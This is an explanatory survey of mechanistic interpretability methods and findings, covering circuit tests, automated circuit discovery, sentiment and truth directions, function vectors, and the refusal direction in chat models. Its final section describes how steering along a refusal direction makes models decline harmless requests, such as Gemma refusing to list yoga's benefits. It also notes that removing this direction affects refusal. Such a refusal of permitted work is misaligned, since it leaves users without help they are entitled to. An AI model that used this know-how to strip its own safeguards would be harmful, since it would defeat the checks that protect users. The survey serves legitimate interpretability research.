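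$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\big]},$$

where $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs. A hypothesis that no path matters scores zero.

They also studied induction in a two-layer attention-only model, where the minimal account again did poorly, explaining 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths for information that first-layer heads copy from the current position raised this to 48.6%, and matching on three tokens raised it to 55.2%. From the remaining errors, they found that one induction head also promotes tokens that have appeared before, whatever their context. Adding paths for this behaviour raised the score to 73.5%. This figure isn't comparable with Redwood Research's 86%, which came from a selected set of tokens and a score in which errors in opposite directions cancel.

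That kind of cancellation also affects Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure, which compares the circuit's average logit difference with the full model's. A circuit whose logit difference is too high on half the prompts and too low by the same amount on the rest would get a perfect score. Taking the absolute difference between circuit and model on each prompt before averaging avoids the problem.

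A good score on path patching shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient on the tested data. Like faithfulness, the test can't show that the set is complete, though it can reject a set that leaves out something necessary.

### Matching an algorithm to the network

Causal scrubbing and path patching test whether the output stays the same after an intervention, while causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* and related work, tests whether it changes as predicted. Researchers write down an algorithm, align one of its variables with part of the network, and intervene on both to check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

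Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, illustrate this with the algorithm that adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. On 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and on 30 + 47 it is 0. Putting the second carry into the first sum makes the algorithm output 32 instead of 42. If some features of the residual stream hold the carry, then patching those features from a run on 30 + 47 should also make the network answer 32. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of input pairs on which the two agree:

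$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\mathcal{N}$ the network, $X$ the variable and $\Pi$ the features aligned with $X$. The values of $X$ and $\Pi$ come from input $c$, and everything else comes from input $b$.

The features can be directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of orthogonal directions to maximise this accuracy, so it amounts to directional patching with directions chosen for their causal effect. On easy school science questions, DAS found directions in Llama-3.1 8B that matched the letter of the right answer with 99% accuracy at the best layer, and its position in the list with 84%. The best layer reached only 65% for the carry.

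The choice of input pairs determines which variables the test can separate. Suppose one prompt has options labeled A to D, with the fourth correct, and a second has options labeled P to S, with the first correct. Transferring the position variable from the second prompt to the first should produce "A", while transferring the answer variable should produce "P". If both prompts used A to D, both predictions would be "A".

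A mismatch is evidence against the pairing of variable and features, but researchers can't tell from it whether the algorithm is wrong or they looked in the wrong place. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of the early work. A more flexible search has the opposite risk. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) warn in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that a sufficiently expressive nonlinear map can find a variable the model does not use by learning to compute it itself. A successful match also doesn't show how the network computes the variable. The multiple-choice algorithm, for example, simply gets the correct position from a lookup table.

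### Pruning edge by edge

All these tests need a hypothesis, and finding one by hand is slow. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided the usual workflow into three steps: choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, choose how finely to divide the model, and patch repeatedly until only the relevant connections remain. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step.

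ACDC treats the model as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one that could read its output, which gives GPT-2 small about 32,000 edges. Starting at the output and working backwards, ACDC takes each edge $w \to v$ in turn and replaces what it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. It deletes the edge permanently if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H\big) < \tau .$$

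$G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the pruned model's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. In effect, ACDC tests a long series of simple causal scrubbing hypotheses, in which each edge either matters or doesn't.

ACDC kept 68 edges on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a year later than 17. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had traced by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

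ACDC tends to miss redundant components. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, deleting the first changes nothing, so ACDC removes it and then keeps the second. It also tends to miss components that work against the answer, and found the negative name movers only at very small thresholds. Its results depend heavily on the metric. For the indirect-object circuit, the area under the ROC curve was 0.87 with the KL divergence but 0.59 with the logit difference. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement with the published edges and 0.5 is chance. For the end-year task, switching to the task's own metric lowered the area from 0.85 to 0.46.

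Published circuits are an imperfect standard for judging automated search methods, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledge. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits and found that removing 20% of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### Attribution patching

Running the model once per edge is expensive. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects of all the patches together from a gradient. If $L$ is the metric and $e$ the activation on an edge, the estimated change in $L$ is

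$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\text{clean}} .$$

This is the first-order term of a Taylor series. Computing it takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which ranks the edges by the absolute value of this estimate and keeps the top $k$.

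EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though its estimates were inaccurate. On a task about completing Python documentation, they agreed poorly with the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. For the outliers, the metric flattened as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so the initial slope exaggerated the full change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. EAP fails completely when the metric is the KL divergence from the unpatched model, because that divergence is at its minimum before any patch, so its gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most edges, then ACDC on the rest.

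EAP can also miss a large effect when the gradient is zero. Suppose $L = \max(0, e)$, with $e = -1$ on the clean prompt and $e = 3$ on the corrupted one. Patching raises $L$ from 0 to 3, but the slope at $e = -1$ is zero, so EAP estimates no change.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

$$a_e = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L\Big(z_{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{m}\,(z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corr}})\Big),$$

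where $z$ stands for the token embeddings. With $m = 1$ this is plain EAP. In the example, suppose $e$ changes in proportion to the embeddings. With $m = 5$, the values of $e$ are 2.2, 1.4, 0.6, −0.2 and −1, the slopes are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the estimate is $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$, much closer to 3. A second version interpolates the activations of each layer instead of the embeddings, which takes longer.

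| Method | Cost for one batch of prompts | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | One forward pass per edge | About 32,000 passes |
| EAP | Two forward passes, one backward | 3 passes |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | $m$ gradient steps | 5 steps |
| EAP-IG (activations) | $m$ gradient steps per layer | 60 steps |

Each gradient step takes a forward and a backward pass, and the last two rows assume $m = 5$.

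Plain EAP's errors can make a circuit unfaithful even when it contains most of the expected components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, reported 0% faithfulness for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the published indirect-object circuit. On a subject–verb agreement task, EAP-IG did much better than EAP at about 250 edges, probably because EAP missed a crucial edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

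### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers had compared these methods on different tasks and with different definitions of faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, fixes both. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is now the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. Since any single cutoff for circuit size would be arbitrary, each method supplies circuits with proportions $k$ of the edges, from 0.1% upwards, and MIB summarises the results in two numbers:

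$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero when the circuits behave exactly like the model, so it better measures how well they explain the model. The table below gives selected CMD scores. Its last column instead gives the area under the ROC curve (higher is better) for a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

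| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

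Averaged over all tasks and models, EAP-IG on inputs did best on both measures, although plain EAP beat it in some columns. Exact patching did surprisingly poorly. It is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. It also measures edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once, though the gradient methods share that weakness. Methods that selected whole components instead of edges did badly because selecting a component includes all its outgoing edges.

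In 2025 three teams submitted eight new methods to a shared task built on the benchmark. One team estimated the edge scores repeatedly on resampled data and discarded edges whose scores had an unstable sign. This gave a CMD of 0.02 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen, but 0.45 for multiple choice in Llama, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG on inputs. Another team averaged the scores of four methods and raised the CPR in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was a clear winner, but did not compare running times.

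A CPR of 2.43 means that, on average, the circuits preferred the right answer far more strongly than the full model did. A circuit can get this result by leaving out components that oppose the answer, so a very high CPR is a sign that the circuit differs from the model it is meant to explain.

The benchmark's circuits describe a model's behaviour across a dataset. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) found that EAP-IG does less well on a single prompt. In GPT-2 small, a 1,000-edge circuit for the indirect-object dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits of the same size for individual prompts recovered less than 50% on average. On astronomy questions in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, EAP-IG needed about a quarter of all edges to beat random selection. Using more gradient steps did not help. Wu and Barez attribute the failures to noisy gradients and to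 interactions between edges that individual scores do not capture. They noticed that paraphrases of a prompt could yield a good circuit when the prompt itself did not, and had more success by sampling several candidate circuits. With this method, circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of performance on general-knowledge questions.

### From edges to functions

Each of these searches outputs a set of edges, sometimes with scores. An edge carries a component's whole output vector, so the set doesn't show which direction in that vector matters or what the receiving component does with it. Conmy and colleagues treat answering those questions as separate work, done after the search. When other researchers used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small chooses "he" or "she", the search pointed to an MLP at the word "is", but they still had to inspect attention patterns and run more path patching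 to work out how information about the name reached the output.

A correct graph can leave out important details of how a circuit works. In the circuit for the Python documentation task, for example, one head performs two functions at different token positions. ACDC recovered the head, but its graph had one node for all positions, so it could not show that the head had two functions.

Comparing circuits by their edges can also miss similarities in function. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) traced circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for different grammatical tasks overlapped little, yet they performed one another's tasks better than tasks involving reasoning or world knowledge.

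## 2023–2025: Tracing sentiment, truth and task directions to attention heads

An automated search starts from a behaviour and returns a set of edges. In 2023 several groups instead started from a direction, which they found in the activations or built from the outputs of particular heads, and then asked how the model uses it.

### Five ways to find a sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues used five methods to find the sentiment direction in the residual stream at the adjective in their templated film reviews. Two were the difference of means and the linear probe. Another two used no labels. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the vector between their centres, while principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most. The fifth was distributed alignment search (DAS), restricted to a single direction.

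DAS is the only one of the five that uses the model's answers. It adjusts a direction $\theta$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\sum_x \big[\text{logit}_\theta(x;\, y_x) - \text{logit}_\theta(x;\, \bar y_x)\big],$$

where $y_x$ is a word that fits review $x$ (such as "great"), $\bar y_x$ is its opposite, and $\text{logit}_\theta$ is the logit after directional patching along $\theta$ from a review with the opposite sentiment. A good direction is therefore one that makes the model give the wrong answer when patched.

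In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities were:

| | K-means | PCA | Difference of means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| K-means | | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| PCA | | | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Difference of means | | | | 0.99 |

No method's direction had a similarity above 0.03 with a random one. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy approximations of the same direction. That seems broadly right, but a similarity of 0.73 still corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees, and the choice of method can matter a lot for interventions. In Pythia-1.4b, patching the DAS direction reversed the answer on every templated review and on 53.5% of real ones, compared with about 17% of real ones for the difference of means and the probe. DAS has an advantage on the templates because it is trained to produce this effect. The result on real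 reviews is better evidence, because Tigges and colleagues trained none of the directions on them. DAS did worse on real reviews when it used more dimensions, reversing 49% of the answers with a two-dimensional subspace and 39% with a three-dimensional one. DAS can also succeed by pushing activations into states that the model doesn't normally produce, which is one reason to compare it with simpler methods.

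The sentiment direction reflects context as well as the sentiment of individual words. Tigges and colleagues took 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", and compared the activation along the direction at the negated word in the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small. With the DAS direction, the sign flipped in 96% of cases, so something between those layers must write to the direction.

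They traced one candidate, a layer 3 neuron whose output weights align with the sentiment direction and that fires on "hesitate" after a negation. Comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate", they found that most of the difference in the neuron's input came from the layer 2 MLP and three attention heads. One of those heads, 1.0, attends from "hesitate" to the previous word when that word is "not", but doesn't when it is "always". They call such examples anecdotal and did not trace the whole negation circuit.

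### The nine-head circuit

For the review task itself, Tigges and colleagues did trace a circuit in GPT-2 small. Each prompt gives an opinion of a movie using one adjective and one verb, such as "great" and "loved", and then begins a conclusion, "This movie is", for the model to finish. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done for indirect objects, and found nine heads:

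| Role | Heads | Attends from → to |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisers | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | second "movie" → adjective and verb |
| Summary readers | 8.5, 9.10 | last token → second "movie" |
| Direct readers | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | last token → adjective and verb |
| Both kinds of reading | 9.2 | last token → adjective and second "movie" |

The direct readers read sentiment from the adjective and verb, as one would expect of a sentiment classifier. The summarisers collect sentiment at the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, and the summary readers read it there. When Tigges and colleagues patched the paths from heads 7.1 and 7.5 through the summary readers, the logit difference shifted by 7% and 4%. The same heads' outputs at other positions had no such effect. These shifts are small, so the direct readers probably account for most of the effect on prompts this short.

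To measure how much of the circuit's effect depends on the sentiment direction, the researchers patched the whole circuit at the adjective and the verb, first along that direction only and then along all directions.

| Patched at adjective and verb | Answers reversed | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction only | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| All directions | 97% | 75% |

The 58.3% is the logit-flip rate, the share of prompts on which the logit difference changed sign, not the share of the circuit's effect that the direction carries. The two can differ a good deal because a flip depends only on whether the logit difference crosses zero. Tigges and colleagues' description of their metric suggests that a fall of 0% means the original logit difference and 100% means the value on the opposite review. If those values are +2 and −2, a fall of 54.8% gives −0.19, which barely reverses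 the answer, and a fall of 75% gives −1, which reverses it by a wider margin. With some variation between prompts, the first patch would probably flip somewhat more than half of the answers and the second nearly all of them.

The falls in logit difference are therefore a better guide to the direction's share, which comes to about 73% (54.8 out of 75). This figure is rough because effects in a nonlinear model need not add up. The remainder means that the circuit also uses information at the adjective and verb that lies outside the direction. Tigges and colleagues say they may have found only the first principal component of several directions, each used for a different sentiment task.

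They studied summarising further in Pythia-2.8b, using short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. The model had to predict how one of them would feel about a gala. Important heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties". With attention patterns frozen, patching the values at the commas alone lowered the logit difference by 37%, patching the words before them lowered it by 38%, and patching both lowered it by 75%. When full stops replaced the commas, the punctuation had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase before it. Inserting 22 irrelevant tokens raised this ratio to 1.15.

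Results were similar on real reviews. Tigges and colleagues used reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the DAS direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. The logit difference fell by 71%, while ablating random directions reduced it by less than 1%.

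Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total loss, but reduced the logit difference by only 18%, a quarter of the total reduction. Replacing the whole activation at every comma with an average had about the same effect (19 points and 17%), so most of what the commas contribute to this task seems to lie along the sentiment direction. The evidence for the direction is thus quite strong on real text, but the evidence for the nine heads is weaker because it comes from templates and a different model.

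### Function vectors

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", which is called in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a vector that represents the task. They built it from the outputs of known attention heads, so they didn't face the usual problem of finding what writes a direction.

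They ranked the heads by activation patching, with averages in place of single activations:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts for a task $t$, each with ten correct examples, and average each head's output at the last token. Call this $\bar a_c^{\,t}$ for head $c$.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short" and the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replace one head's output with its average, and measure the increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

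$$f(\tilde p \mid a_c := \bar a_c^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

4. Average this increase over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest scores.

In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 448 heads, they used 18 tasks for the ranking and kept ten heads, most of them in the early-middle layers. At the last token, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs,

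$$v_t = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_c^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of heads they kept.

To test it, Todd and colleagues added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

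| | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J + average residual stream | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J + function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B + function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The second row shows the effect of adding the average of the whole residual stream from prompts that demonstrate the task. That average includes everything the ten heads had written by that layer, along with much else. The vector built from only the selected heads was far more effective, and it also worked in ordinary sentences. After a prompt that asks what comes to mind for a given word, GPT-J produced the antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. For a few tasks, including synonyms and sentiment classification, the vector had little effect without examples.

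Todd and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the vector simply raises the logits of plausible answers. First, if adding a fixed vector $v$ to the embedding of "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then $2v = 0$, so $v$ would be zero. Second, they built new vectors that promote nearly the same words as the originals, and these performed worse. Matching the top 100 words gave 4.8% accuracy on antonyms, against 48.2% for the real vector, though the gap was smaller for capitals, at 58.1% against 83.2%. Third, the vector has almost no effect in late layers, where a vector that acted directly on the logits would work as well as anywhere. Later components must therefore use the function vector to carry out the task, but the experiments do not identify them.

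Some function vectors can also be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for giving the first country's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples. When they used the same method to translate the last item into French, the model was right 6% of the time, compared with 45% with ten examples. Averaging over many prompts hides how any one prompt produces its vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate vector from each prompt to study what the individual examples contribute.

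### Function-vector heads or induction heads?

Adding a function vector is enough to make a model perform a task, but the model might normally rely on something else. Induction heads were the standard explanation of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

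They gave every head two scores. The function-vector score was the one Todd and colleagues used. The induction score was the share of a head's attention that fits the prefix-matching pattern, measured on a random sequence repeated once. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the scores are correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

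Because of this correlation, removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their mean ablations, sparing the top 2% of one kind of head when they ablated the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it greatly. In the smallest model, ablating either kind had about the same effect.

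Earlier work had reached a different conclusion partly because it measured in-context learning differently, by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. This comparison shows how much the model benefits from a longer context. On this measure, induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Both conclusions can be true because they concern different meanings of "in-context learning".

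The comparison still somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score measures how much a head helps on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures attention to random tokens, without any task. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by ranking the heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others. Their result is good evidence that larger models don't mainly use standard copying heads for few-shot tasks, but it doesn't rule out more abstract relatives of those heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found heads in Llama-3-70B that continue patterns of abstract roles, such as ABA, and that are distinct from standard induction heads.

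Ablating a trained model also can't show which components it needed during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads emerged at around step 16,000. Many of them had earlier been strong induction heads and lost that behaviour as their function-vector scores rose, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models learn the later mechanism, but they did not test this by removing induction heads during training. Their ablations also don't show how the heads assemble the vector from the examples, which is part of the full in-context learning circuit.

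### Where patching located truth

Researchers knew which attention heads wrote the function vectors, but they knew only where the information about truth was located. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models prompts that ended with a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked the models to label it TRUE or FALSE. They then patched in the residual stream from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and one layer at a time.

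In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations mattered. The first was at the city's name and probably represents the city. The last was at the end of the prompt, where the model had already computed its answer. The middle group was at the final word of the statement and the full stop after it, and Marks and Tegmark inferred that it holds the statement's truth value. Like the commas in the sentiment experiments, this position has no relevant meaning of its own, but the model collects information about a whole clause there. The experiment patched the whole residual stream, so it located the information but did not identify any head that writes or reads it. The largest model (70 billion parameters) showed the same pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words.

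They next found truth directions in the middle group and shifted the activations along them. Let $PD$ be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. For shifts from false to true, they measured

$$\frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-},$$

where $+$ and $-$ stand for true and false statements and the asterisk marks the shifted runs. A score of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

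In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction computed from statements about cities scored 0.77 when used to intervene on statements about Spanish words. A logistic-regression probe trained on the same city statements scored only 0.13, although both methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Such a probe may tilt away from the truth direction to reduce interference from another feature, which improves classification but can weaken the intervention. The difference in intervention scores nearly disappeared in the largest model (0.58 against 0.55).

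Marks and Tegmark ran a control that complicates this result. They took the difference of means between non-factual texts ending in a likely word and those ending in an unlikely one. The resulting direction classified truth poorly overall, but it scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. True statements about Spanish words are also much more probable as text than false ones (the correlation was 0.95 in the largest model), so this test can't cleanly separate a truth direction from a plausibility direction.

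### Why a truth direction might form

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why a model would represent truth along a direction. It suggests that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, so a model that detects a falsehood can better predict what comes next.

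They support this with a corpus of news articles, in which pairs of events labelled "certain-false" appear in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence because the label marks events that the text presents as not having happened, and an accurate article can report those too. Their model of how the direction forms is more informative.

It is a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP. Each training sequence has a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and a second attribute $y'$, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the number of attributes is large, knowing which case applies saves the model up to

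$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when it predicts $y'$, or one full bit at $\rho = 0.5$.

Let $e$ stand for a token's input embedding, $u$ for the vector that raises a token's logit, and $g(x)$ for the right attribute of $x$. The head attends equally to all positions so far, and training gives its value matrix $W$ (which here includes the output step) a simple structure:

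$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y,$$

with all four coefficients positive. The first equation recalls the attribute that belongs to the subject and subtracts the subject. The second does roughly the reverse for the attribute.

Set every coefficient to 1. For "France, Paris" the terms cancel completely:

$$-e_{\text{France}} + e_{\text{France}} + u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Paris}} = 0.$$

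For "France, Rome", the terms do not cancel, and their sum, $-e_{\text{France}} + e_{\text{Italy}} + u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$, has length 2. A false statement therefore leaves a longer vector in the residual stream than a true one.

A difference in length alone does not give a direction that separates true pairs from false ones. Before normalisation, the residual stream at the attribute is the sum of a term that depends on the subject and a term that depends on the attribute. Any linear score must then have the same total for the two true pairs, France–Paris and Italy–Rome, as for the two false pairs, France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false ones below it.

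Normalisation changes this by dividing the stream by its length. Suppose the stream also contains a part of length 1 that is the same in every sequence, and ignore the token's own embedding and the averaging over positions. The total length is 1 for the true pair and $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.24$ for the false one. After division, the constant part has length 1 for the true pair and 0.45 for the false one, so projecting onto it separates true from false.

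The same rescaling also helps prediction at the second subject. After a true statement, it enlarges the logits, making the model more confident in the fact it has memorised about $x'$, whereas after a false one, the logits for $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ are tied.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained every parameter of a one-layer model, including its attention and embeddings, and a linear classifier again worked only after normalisation. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small transformers with MLPs went through the same two phases when trained on short factual sentences, one relation at a time.

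The evidence from a larger model, Llama-3-8B, is only about behaviour. Putting false sentences instead of true ones before a factual prompt made the right answer up to 4.5 times less likely, and adding a truth direction at layer 11 made it more likely again. Both results fit the hypothesis that the model tracks whether its context is truthful, but they don't show that cancellation in a value matrix followed by normalisation produces the direction. Ravfogel and colleagues think it unlikely that the same mechanism applies to real models. Their model also has only one relation per subject, whereas a large model needs a truth signal that works across many kinds of fact.

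*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, by the independent researcher Vicidomini (2026), looks more directly for what builds the direction in trained models. Across 14 small models, attention contributed more than the MLP in the layer where truth was easiest to read, and one layer later the MLP's contribution pointed against the direction. Removing the part of the MLP's output that lay along the direction made truth easier to read again in 17 of 18 tests. These results fit an account in which attention does the comparing, but the study measured how well a direction classifies statements, not what the model answers. It also examined whole layers and did not identify individual heads.

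A single truth direction may be the wrong target. Vicidomini fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. It did so 98% of the time for new affirmative statements, but only 8% of the time for negated ones. A circuit that writes this direction would therefore have to handle negation separately or represent something narrower than truth.

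## 2023–2026: Refusal, from circuit search to direction and back

The refusal direction that Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 came out of an unfinished search for a circuit. In December 2023, Arditi and his teammate Oscar Obeso tried to work out how Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat turns a harmful request into a refusal.

### Six heads in Llama-2

They wrote 32 prompts of the form "Tell me how to make a …", half ending in a harmful object such as a gun and half in a harmless one such as a pie. Their metric was the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure". They ran the model on a harmless prompt and patched in activations from a harmful one.

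As expected, patching early layers at the object's position replaced the pie with the gun, and patching late layers at the last position replaced the model's answer. But patching layers 5 to 15 also had a strong effect at a token just after the request, in the fixed text that marks the end of the user's message. Patching that token at layer 9 made the model refuse, though it still identified the request as being about a pie. So the model seems to represent what the user wants separately from whether the request is harmful.

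Most of this effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Patching just six heads made the model decline harmless requests, and doubling their outputs made the refusals more explicit. But suppressing the same heads on harmful prompts did not stop the model from refusing, so it must have had other ways to produce refusals.

For all six heads, the average output differed between harmful and harmless prompts in a similar direction, so Arditi and Obeso averaged these differences into one vector. Adding this vector at the template token also induced refusal, so they now had a direction and knew some of the heads that wrote it.

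A larger team continued the project with activation patching, path patching and attribution patching. They found the rough outline of a circuit but gained little insight from it, and turned from components to features. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, later called the direction a "fallback idea" in a comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the blog post that previewed the 2024 paper. A footnote in the post suggests that the circuit search made little progress because models learn to refuse during fine-tuning, which seems to adjust existing circuits instead of building new ones.

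### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful one at every layer and every template token after the instruction. Each difference was a candidate direction. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while changing little else. Adding it at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be harmful.

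This and the effect of removing the direction are strong evidence that refusal depends on the direction in models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. There is much less evidence about components, and it comes only from the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads whose outputs at the last token projected most strongly onto the direction. This ranking misses heads that contribute indirectly. The eight heads normally attend to the instruction. In the one case studied where other text drew their attention away from the instruction, their projections onto the direction fell sharply, so their outputs seem to depend on the instruction.

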